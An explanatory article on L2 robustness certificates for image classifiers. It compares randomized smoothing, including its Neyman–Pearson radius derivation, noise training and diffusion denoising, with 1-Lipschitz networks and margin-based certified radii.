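# 1-Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as sources of L2 robustness certificates

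## What an L2 certificate says and how it is scored

An L2 robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier will assign the same class to an input after any change whose Euclidean length is below a given bound. Such certificates are studied in adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, and most of the work on them concerns image classifiers. The two dominant methods are randomized smoothing and 1-Lipschitz networks. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote over the classifier's answers. A 1-Lipschitz network is designed or trained so that its output cannot change by more than its input does.

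### Adversarial perturbations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that deep networks classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change every time, and people could hardly see it. The best-known picture of the effect comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, computed whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's error, and moved every value in that direction by about one step of an 8-bit image file. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the picture's caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

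A classifier that copes well with random noise can still fail on a far smaller change of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which left them barely readable to a person, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Changes designed to fool the same network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

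Many defences followed, and stronger attacks broke many of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that testing a defence with an attack shows at most that this attack failed. A certificate is instead a proof that the prediction stays the same under every perturbation within its radius, including those from attacks not yet invented.

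### What the certificate covers

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Each number is a coordinate. If a perturbation δ changes the d coordinates by δ₁, …, δ_d, its L2 norm is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²),

which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. The certified radius at an input is the L2 distance within which a method proves that the prediction cannot change. It depends on the method as well as on the classifier. Every classifier has some true distance from a given input to the nearest point where its answer flips, and a valid certified radius never exceeds that distance but may fall well short of it.

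A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every input "cat" is useless, yet its certified radius is infinite at every input.

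For this reason the standard score counts only correct predictions. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Many papers call it CRA (certified robust accuracy) or VRA (verified robust accuracy). Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test inputs. The "cat" classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius on a test set with ten equally common classes. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that larger radii do not by themselves raise the score, because the prediction must also be correct, and the heavier noise used to get a larger radius makes correct predictions harder.

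Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which at radius r is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that no perturbation of size up to r can flip. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) points out that when a method fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable or the proof technique may be too loose. Attacks give an upper bound on the same quantity. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, a method certifies 500 of them at radius 0.5, and the best available attack flips 150 of the other 300. Certified accuracy is 50% and accuracy under attack is 65%. True robust accuracy is somewhere between the two, because the remaining 150 correctly labeled images were neither certified nor flipped.

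When one method leads another by five points in certified accuracy, the score alone is not enough to tell whether its classifier is more robust or whether the two classifiers are equally robust and its proof is tighter.

Randomized smoothing estimates the vote from a finite sample, so each certificate has a small failure probability, usually 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues therefore report "approximate" certified accuracy, and they found that it differs negligibly from the exact quantity when the failure probability is small.

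### The datasets and the size of a radius

Papers usually report results on four datasets of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane and frog, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The version of ImageNet that classification papers use has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive the images at 224 × 224 pixels.

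Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, while papers on smoothing usually use round numbers such as 0.5 and 1.0. All of these are L2 lengths on the 0–1 scale. A perturbation of length r that moves all d coordinates by the same amount moves each one by r/√d. The table gives that movement in units of 1/255, the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

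| Radius | As a fraction | Steps per coordinate, CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates) | Steps per coordinate, ImageNet (150,528 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 36/255 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.28 | 72/255 | 1.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.42 | 108/255 | 1.95 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 255/255 | 4.60 | 0.66 |

These are small changes. On ImageNet, even a perturbation of L2 length 1.0, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by less than one step. The panda perturbation changed every coordinate by about one step. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that gives an L2 length of about 1.5, so a certificate of radius 1.0 at that photograph would not have covered it.

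An attacker can also concentrate the change in fewer pixels. According to Cohen and colleagues, a length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A certificate of that radius covers all of these changes. It does not cover changes that are large in L2 but trivial to a person. For example, shifting a detailed photograph a few pixels to the left usually puts it far outside any radius in the table.

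The same radius also means different things on different datasets. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so changing every coordinate by the same amount produces an L2 distance seven times as large. By that measure, a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet is about equal to 36/255 on CIFAR-10. However, Cohen and colleagues stress that a high-resolution image stays recognisable under heavier noise, so smoothing can use more noise on ImageNet and certify larger radii. Even so, scores at a radius of 0.5 on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

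### Reading a curve of certified accuracy

Papers often plot certified accuracy (vertical axis) against radius (horizontal axis). The curve for a single classifier starts at or near clean accuracy, because at radius zero only the answer has to be correct, and it never rises as the radius grows. A smoothed classifier may start a little lower because it sometimes abstains. A height of 40% at radius 0.5 means that 40% of the test images are both correctly classified and certified to a radius of at least 0.5.

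For smoothing, the curve declines gradually and then drops abruptly to zero, because a finite number of noisy samples limits the certifiable radius even when the classifier assigns every sample the same class. A Lipschitz network has no such limit, and its curve declines gradually to zero as fewer predictions are confident enough to certify at larger radii.

The certified accuracy curves of two classifiers can cross. A smoothed classifier with little noise scores well at small radii but certifies nothing at large ones, and adding more noise extends the range of certified radii at the expense of accuracy near zero. Cohen and colleagues report the result from the best noise level for each radius, so neighbouring rows in their tables can describe different classifiers and should not be read as points on a single classifier's curve.

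Some papers summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the average certified radius when misclassified inputs count as zero. Very large radii on a few easy images can therefore produce the same average as moderate radii on many. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against using this metric. Certified accuracy at stated radii is a safer basis for comparison.

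### The Lipschitz constant and the margin

Two more quantities explain where a certificate can come from. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. In words, the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For a classifier the condition applies to the scores that it computes for the classes, since the final answer jumps from one class to another and no jump satisfies such a bound. The margin is the highest class score minus the second highest.

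For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number x and chooses between two classes. The class "near zero" always scores 2, and the class "far from zero" scores |x|, a function with Lipschitz constant 1. At x = 5 the scores are 2 and 5, so the classifier chooses "far from zero" with a margin of 3. Since |x| cannot change by more than x does, a shift of less than 3 cannot reduce the margin to zero, and the certified radius is 3. In this example the radius is exact, because the answer flips at x = 2.

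Multiplying both scores by ten raises the margin to 30 and leaves every answer the same, but it also raises the Lipschitz constant to 10, so their ratio is still 3. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee robustness without a limit on how fast the scores can change. Brau and colleagues show this on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

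The example also shows how a certificate can be true and weak. Go back to the original scores and suppose that one could prove only that the constant is at most 6. The certified radius would be 3/6 = 0.5, although the real distance to the flip is still 3. Ordinary deep networks suffer from this in an extreme form, because the easy way to bound their constant is to multiply the constants of all the layers, and the product usually overshoots badly. (With real networks, where several scores can move at once and in opposite directions, the division also picks up a factor of √2.)

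### The two positions

Cohen and colleagues argued for randomized smoothing on the grounds that it requires no assumptions about the base classifier, the ordinary network that casts the votes, so that network can have any size and design. Robustness to an adversary then reduces to accuracy under Gaussian noise, which ordinary training can handle.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) favor 1-Lipschitz networks because they think a certificate should follow from the network's construction, so that it is deterministic and takes little compute to obtain. They attribute the poor results of such networks on large datasets mainly to computationally demanding methods of keeping the layers within their bound, and they expect better architectures to improve with scale, as the rest of deep learning has.

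The two sides disagree on four points. The first is how strong the guarantee is and how much computation it takes. Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) says it usually takes tens of thousands of passes through the network to certify each input. A Lipschitz network needs one pass. The second is whether the Lipschitz bound itself limits accuracy. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats lower clean accuracy as a structural drawback of the approach, but the loss seen in networks trained so far may be avoidable in principle. The third and fourth are matters of measurement, namely how each method performs at small and large radii and whether Lipschitz networks have caught up on ImageNet.

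## The case for Gaussian smoothing

### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing turns the base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise corrupts the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Geometrically, f divides the space of images into regions, one for each class. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and g returns the class whose region holds the largest share of the cloud.

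The noise is far longer than the perturbations that smoothing guards against. With σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has an L2 length of about 28 on CIFAR-10 and about 194 on ImageNet, while the certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest, fairly, that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. The certificate itself depends only on the noise in the direction of the perturbation, where the standard deviation is σ. A perturbation of length 0.5 therefore shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by one standard deviation. The original and shifted distributions still overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change very much.

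The mathematical problem is to work out how much the vote shares can change. According to Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and co-authors gave the first proof in 2019, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised computation reveals about its input. Another group then used information theory to prove a larger radius, but both radii were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible base classifier, which gives the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use certificates, still ranks this worst-case approach as the best performing of the three.

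### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Let A be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x, and B the runner-up, with probabilities p_A and p_B. For a deep network these probabilities have to be estimated from samples, but suppose for now that they are known. An attacker changes x to x + δ. The proof has to show that f still returns A more often than any other class on noisy copies of x + δ, using only p_A and p_B as information about f.

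Imagine designing f so that the attack does as much damage as possible. The designer must give the label A to a region that holds a share p_A of the cloud around x, and wants that region to hold as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. The best points to label A are those where the new cloud is thin compared with the old one. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by the density of the old one is

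exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. So the designer should label everything up to some flat boundary perpendicular to δ as A, and everything beyond it as something else. Each side of such a boundary is called a half-space. This reasoning comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the most powerful statistical test for telling which of two distributions produced a sample.

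The position of the boundary follows from p_A. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the old cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, and the half-space then holds a share of

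Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

No base classifier that starts with p_A can do worse than this. The same argument in the opposite direction shows that the share of B can rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same two bounds and notes that they hold whatever the architecture of the model and whatever the input. A keeps its lead as long as the lower bound on its share exceeds the upper bound on the share of B. Since Φ is an increasing function, it is enough to compare the expressions inside the brackets, and the condition becomes

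‖δ‖ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The right-hand side is the certified radius.

The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and substituting 1 − p_A for p_B simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues use this version in practice because it leaves only one probability to estimate, and because they found that the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up. When the remaining votes are spread over many classes, the short formula gives a much smaller radius than the full one. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the short one gives 0.13. The short formula gives no certificate if p_A is below one half.

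### The radius in numbers

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier returns the top class on 99% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. For any such classifier, the top class keeps at least 91% of the votes after a perturbation of length 0.5 and at least 63% after one of length 1.0. At 1.16 the guarantee falls to 50%, and beyond that another class could win.

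The table gives the radius from the short formula for other vote shares and noise levels.

| Share of votes for the top class | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

Doubling the noise doubles the radius only if the vote share stays the same, and the share usually changes. If going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1.0 reduces the share at some image from 99% to 75%, the radius shrinks from 1.16 to 0.67. The best noise level is therefore a compromise that differs from image to image.

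Smoothing need not get relatively weaker as images get larger, even though the formula does not include the number of coordinates, because larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of four pixels in a noisy image into one halves the standard deviation of the noise. A 224 × 224 image with σ = 1.0 is therefore at least as easy to recognise as its 112 × 112 version with σ = 0.5, and it allows twice the radius.

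### What it means for the radius to be tight

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that can be certified without knowing more about f. Any longer perturbation, in any direction, changes the smoothed prediction of some base classifier that has the given vote shares, namely a half-space classifier like the one in the proof. The perturbations that the vote shares alone can certify as safe therefore form exactly an L2 ball, which is why Gaussian noise suits L2 certificates.

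For a particular base classifier, the certified radius can still be far smaller than the smoothed classifier's true robust radius. Consider a classifier on the number line that returns "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else, smoothed with σ = 1. At 0, it returns "yes" on about 54% of noisy samples, which gives a certified radius of only about 0.1. But that percentage is higher at every other point, so the smoothed classifier always returns "yes" and no perturbation can change its answer. By contrast, for a two-class linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

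Real networks lie somewhere between these cases. The certificate may be loose because the proof uses only the base classifier's votes.

### The same radius from a Lipschitz bound

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) derives the same formula from the slope of the smoothed probabilities. Its proof is shorter and shows how similar smoothing is to using a 1-Lipschitz network.

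For a given class, p(x) is the probability that f returns that class on a noisy copy of x. The output of f jumps at a boundary, but p(x) changes gradually because a small change in x moves only a little of the noise distribution across the boundary. Salman and colleagues first show that p has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. This bound gives a certificate, but its radius is needlessly small for confident predictions. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.31 instead of 1.16. Even if f returned the same class on every noisy copy, the certified radius would be only about 0.63σ.

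The bound is wasteful because the slope of p never exceeds about 0.4/σ, and it comes close to that only when p is near one half. Near 0 or 1 it has to flatten out, since a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. The steepest possible slope at a point where the probability equals p is

φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The half-space attains this slope, for the same reason as before: among all regions that hold a share p of the cloud, it gains or loses the most when the cloud moves.

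We can measure the probability in standard deviations by using Φ⁻¹(p(x)) instead of p(x). By the chain rule, this multiplies the slope by 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which cancels the numerator above and leaves 1/σ. So Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier.

A perturbation δ can lower the rescaled score of A by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise that of B by at most the same amount. The gap between the two scores is initially Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), so it cannot close until ‖δ‖ reaches σ/2 times that value. This certified radius is the same as the one from the half-space argument.

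This certificate is a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound, like the certificate from a 1-Lipschitz network. The division introduces a factor of 2 rather than √2 because the bound applies to each class's score separately. A 1-Lipschitz network needs restrictions on its layers to get its bound, whereas smoothing gets one by averaging over noise, without changing the network.

### Why any base classifier will do

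Cohen and colleagues consider it essential that the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may even be a random function. They write that it is unclear which assumptions of good behaviour, if any, modern networks satisfy, and that analysing a large network's decision boundary in detail seems computationally infeasible. Smoothing needs only the network's predictions, and Brau and colleagues, whose tutorial argues for Lipschitz networks, agree that it can treat any base model as a black box.

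For its defenders, this means that smoothing benefits from progress made elsewhere. A better architecture, a larger training set or a longer pretraining run that helps a network recognise noisy images also increases its certified radii, without a new proof. Salman and colleagues tested this with extra data. They pretrained networks on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In a separate experiment, they added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data and labelled them using an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Both methods raised certified accuracy, mostly at small radii, with slight or no gains at radii of 1.0 and above.

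Defenders also argue that the noise level σ is a simple control, since raising it can certify larger radii without changing the architecture or the formula.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but obtaining useful radii takes work on that classifier. A network trained only on clean photographs may classify noisy ones almost at random, in which case the theorem certifies very little. Cohen and colleagues explain that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost none of a Gaussian's probability mass lies near its centre, so noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones, and the network's training data contains nothing like the inputs it has to classify. Lin and colleagues list the need for a noise-aware base model as a practical limitation of smoothing.

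### Training the base classifier for noise

The simplest remedy is to train on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to each training image, with the same σ they would use for certification, and otherwise trained the network as usual. They justified this with a calculation. Ideally, training would maximise the logarithm of the probability that f labels a noisy copy correctly. Gradient methods cannot handle the hard choice of class in that probability, so the calculation replaces it with the network's smooth output probabilities. Ordinary training on noisy images maximises a lower bound on the resulting objective. This supports the method but doesn't show that it is the best one, and they suspected that it could be improved.

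Salman and colleagues found some. Their method, SmoothAdv, adapts adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the network at every step and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. SmoothAdv directs the attack at the smoothed classifier. For each training image it does the following:

1. Draw a few noise vectors, between one and eight.
2. Search for a nearby image at which the average probability of the correct class over those noisy copies is as low as possible. The search takes up to ten steps and reuses the same noise throughout.
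3. Add the noise to the image found in this way and train the base classifier to label the result correctly.

The choice of what to minimise in step 2 matters. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities over the noisy copies and then computes one loss. An earlier attack, which Cohen and colleagues tried and found ineffective, computed a loss for each copy and averaged the losses. Suppose that one attack leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 on two noisy copies, and another leaves it with 0.4 on both. The average loss is 2.31 for the first attack and 0.92 for the second, because the logarithm makes the loss on the 0.01 copy very large. Averaging the losses therefore favours the first attack, but the second does more harm to the smoothed classifier because it leaves a smoothed probability of 0.4 rather than 0.5.

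Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training on the base classifier alone, with and without added noise, but SmoothAdv gave better certificates than either. The attack used in training only improves the base classifier, and the certificate still comes from the smoothing theorem. SmoothAdv makes training slower and sometimes slightly reduces clean accuracy. Allowing the attack larger perturbations lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones.

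Other groups changed the training objective. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) summarises three of their methods. MACER maximises the certified radius directly, Consistency training penalises votes that vary in the neighbourhood of an image, and SmoothMix trains on mixtures of clean and attacked images. All three require a network built specially for certification, so a pretrained classifier cannot be used unchanged.

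### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and co-authors proposed in 2020, avoids this by splitting the base classifier into two parts. A denoiser estimates the clean image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The same certificate applies because the two parts together are just another function f. But the 2020 version still required training a denoiser for the purpose, and the denoised images had to be good enough for a classifier that had not been trained on noisy images.

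Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) noticed in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that existing diffusion models were suitable denoisers. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. It learns to do this by estimating the clean original from images with every amount of Gaussian noise added, which is the task that denoised smoothing requires.

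The two methods only describe noise differently. Smoothing adds noise to an unchanged image. A diffusion model, at step t of its schedule, expects an image multiplied by √α_t plus noise with variance 1 − α_t, where α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Multiplying the smoothed input by √α_t makes the two match, provided that

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

So one looks up the step that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image and passes it to the model. For example, noise with σ = 0.5 on the usual colour scale from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 1 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models use, and the equation gives α_t = 0.5. One can set σ at will by looking up a different step, with no new training.

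Image generation repeats the denoising many times, but Carlini and colleagues apply the denoiser once and use its first estimate of the clean image. This is much faster, which matters because each certificate needs thousands of noisy copies, and it also made the classifiers more accurate. They suggest that the first estimate already contains all the information about the original image that remains in the noisy copy. Each further step destroys some of that information by adding fresh noise, and the model fills in details of its own, which in effect determine what the picture shows before it reaches the classifier.

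The ImageNet experiment combined a public 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a public 305-million-parameter classifier, without retraining either. The combination greatly improved on earlier smoothing methods at small radii but fell behind specially trained classifiers at the largest ones. Some of the gain came from data, because the pretrained models had learned from more images than the networks they were compared with. Defenders of smoothing see the ability to use such models as the main argument for it. But using them makes the result weaker evidence about the certification method itself, since we don't know how a Lipschitz network would do with the same resources.

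*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) used a text-to-image generator as the denoiser for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. The method needs no training images from the task, and a few synthetic images from the generator are enough to adapt it.

### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 add

Hedayatnia and colleagues looked for the weak point of diffusion denoising and found it in the errors of the denoiser. If the denoiser misjudges the noise, the classifier receives

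clean image + σ × (true noise − estimated noise),

with the noise measured in units of one standard deviation. The error therefore counts for more as σ grows. In 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, the distance between the original and the denoised image did increase with the noise level, both in L2 length and on a measure of perceptual similarity. The classifier then has to work on images unlike those it learned from, a problem known as covariate shift. This may help to explain why the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues did less well at large radii, and why fine-tuning the classifier improved their CIFAR-10 results.

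Hedayatnia and colleagues address this problem with a new kind of adversarial training. For each training image, they draw random noise and adjust it step by step so that the denoised image misleads the classifier as much as possible. They then train the classifier on these images and leave the diffusion model unchanged, because retraining it would take far more computation. They report the best results to date on three datasets, based on their own comparison. The method is less convenient than ordinary denoised smoothing because it can't use an existing classifier without further training.

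*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses another limitation of standard smoothing, its use of one noise level σ for every image. The paper shows that the σ giving the largest radius varies widely across the CIFAR-10 test set. However, choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the proof. If a small perturbation changes the chosen σ from 0.5 to 0.25, the perturbed image goes to a different smoothed classifier, which the original certificate doesn't cover.

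They prove that the certificate survives as long as σ stays constant within the certified region around the image. To guarantee this, they apply smoothing twice:

1. A first smoothed classifier looks at the image and chooses a noise level from a short list. Its own certificate gives a radius within which that choice cannot change.
2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen noise level to label the image and certifies the label in the usual way.

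The certified radius is the smaller of the two, so if the choice of noise level is safe up to 0.9 and the label up to 1.16, it is 0.9. Sun and colleagues found that splitting the allowed failure probability between the two stages has a negligible effect on the radius. To train the first stage, they estimate each training image's radius at every noise level on the list, using 100 noisy copies, and record the level that gives the largest radius.

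The proof builds on the Lipschitz argument of Salman and colleagues. Sun and colleagues report that earlier work based on the Neyman–Pearson argument could allow σ to vary only slightly between images. Other methods had to store a record of past test images, so the answer to one query could depend on earlier queries. Dual smoothing needs no such record and adds about 60% to the computation at prediction time. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, it did better than earlier variable-noise methods at most radii. The first stage can also choose between ready-made classifiers, each suited to a different noise level.

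Two other proposals change the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) replaces the single pass of noising and denoising with a process that guides a diffusion model from pure noise towards the input over several steps. The certificate covers the randomness of the whole sequence. *CEAR* (2026) trains an ensemble of networks that classify together on noise of varying strength. Its certified accuracy declines more slowly with radius than that of the same kind of ensemble without the varying noise, possibly because the networks share fewer mistakes.

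Diffusion denoising is still the benchmark for methods that need less compute. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method without a diffusion model and reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than every competitor in its comparison except the diffusion-based ones. It runs 9 to 12 times faster than those.

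## The case for 1-Lipschitz networks

The layers of a 1-Lipschitz network guarantee its Lipschitz bound, whereas a smoothed classifier gets its bound from the noise added to its input. The network's robustness certificate then follows from the class scores it already computes to make a prediction.

### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores and suppose that its Lipschitz constant is at most L. A perturbation δ then moves the whole vector by at most L‖δ‖. Say that this lowers the score of the leading class by a and raises the score of some rival by b. Both changes belong to the same movement, so

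a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².

The lead over the rival shrinks by a + b. Under this limit the sum is largest when a and b both equal L‖δ‖/√2, and it then comes to √2·L‖δ‖. In other words, the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L. Every rival starts at least the full margin behind, so none can draw level until √2·L‖δ‖ reaches the margin:

certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this and built a training method on it.

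With L = 1, a margin of 0.40 gives a radius of 0.40/1.414, or 0.283. That is just enough to cover a perturbation of 72/255 (0.282), but well short of 108/255, which requires a margin of about 0.60.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version for networks whose last layer is linear. This layer computes the score of class i as the dot product of a weight vector wᵢ and the features from the layers below. The difference between the scores of i and j therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ times that of the lower layers. Suppose the lower layers have a constant of 1 and a two-class network has weight vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60°. The difference between the vectors also has length 1, so a margin of 0.40 certifies a radius of 0.40. The general formula certifies only 0.23, because it uses the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector, which is 1.22.

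### Why an ordinary network gets almost nothing

The formula holds for any network with a known L, and Brau and colleagues point out that nearly every feed-forward network has a finite one (networks with attention layers are the exception). But L can be too large to certify a useful radius. If one layer can stretch a change by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together can stretch it by at most 6, so multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound for the network. The constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, and a margin of 10 then certifies a radius of about 0.000007.

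Such a product is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the two are equal only if each layer receives the change in the direction it stretches most. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their individual constants is 4.

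Tsuzuku and colleagues found that, for a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the product bound was about 40 times their estimate of the network's true Lipschitz constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median distance at which an attack succeeded was 0.97.

A better estimate of L would have recovered much of that factor of 80. For many networks, though, the true constant is also large, so the network itself and its training have to change. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Brau and colleagues, the margin of the ordinary ResNet-56 fell at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, so even with perfect knowledge of that network, no method could certify a radius above 0.07 at that image. The 1-Lipschitz network certified 0.24 there with a margin of about 0.34, because its margin cannot fall faster than 1.41 per unit.

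Tsuzuku and colleagues computed the product bound at every training step and penalized it in the loss. On the same small network, this made the classifier smoother and tightened the bound to only 1.42 times the estimated true Lipschitz constant. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the median distance at which the attack had fooled the ordinary network.

It worked less well on a deeper network. They trained a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers, and it kept 55% accuracy under attacks of length 0.5, compared with 21% for an ordinary network. But the median certified radius on the test images was only 0.029. A stronger attack might have narrowed the gap between the attack results and the certificates, but much of that gap probably came from the product bound, which can become looser as layers are added.

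Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that local Lipschitz bounds have no advantage in principle over a global one, even though a certificate at x with radius ε depends only on how steep the network is within ε of x. Local bounds also require a new computation for every image. If local bounds certify a finite set of points at radius ε, points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. A new classifier can then use as its score the distance to a boundary drawn halfway between neighbouring points with different labels. This score has slope 1 everywhere, and every point is more than ε from the boundary, so a single global constant certifies them all. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists. Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find it, and that the computed bound may be loose even when the true constant is small.

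### Why layers should preserve length

The usual remedy for the product bound is to limit every layer's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1 at any depth. The resulting certificate is valid but may be too small to be useful. A layer with a constant of 1 cannot lengthen any vector but may shorten most of them, which can shrink the margin while the certificate still divides it by 1.

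The shortening compounds across layers. If each of 20 layers preserves 90% of a change's length, only about 12% of it reaches the output. The class scores then change about eight times less than the bound allows, so the certified radii are too small by about the same factor. Gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the layers during training, so the early layers learn slowly.

In a two-class problem, the difference between the class scores is zero on the decision boundary. If this difference is 1-Lipschitz, its size at x is at most the distance from x to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which the two are equal. The size of the difference then grows at a rate of exactly 1 as x moves directly away from the boundary. Wherever the network's slope falls below 1, the certificate starts to underestimate the true radius.

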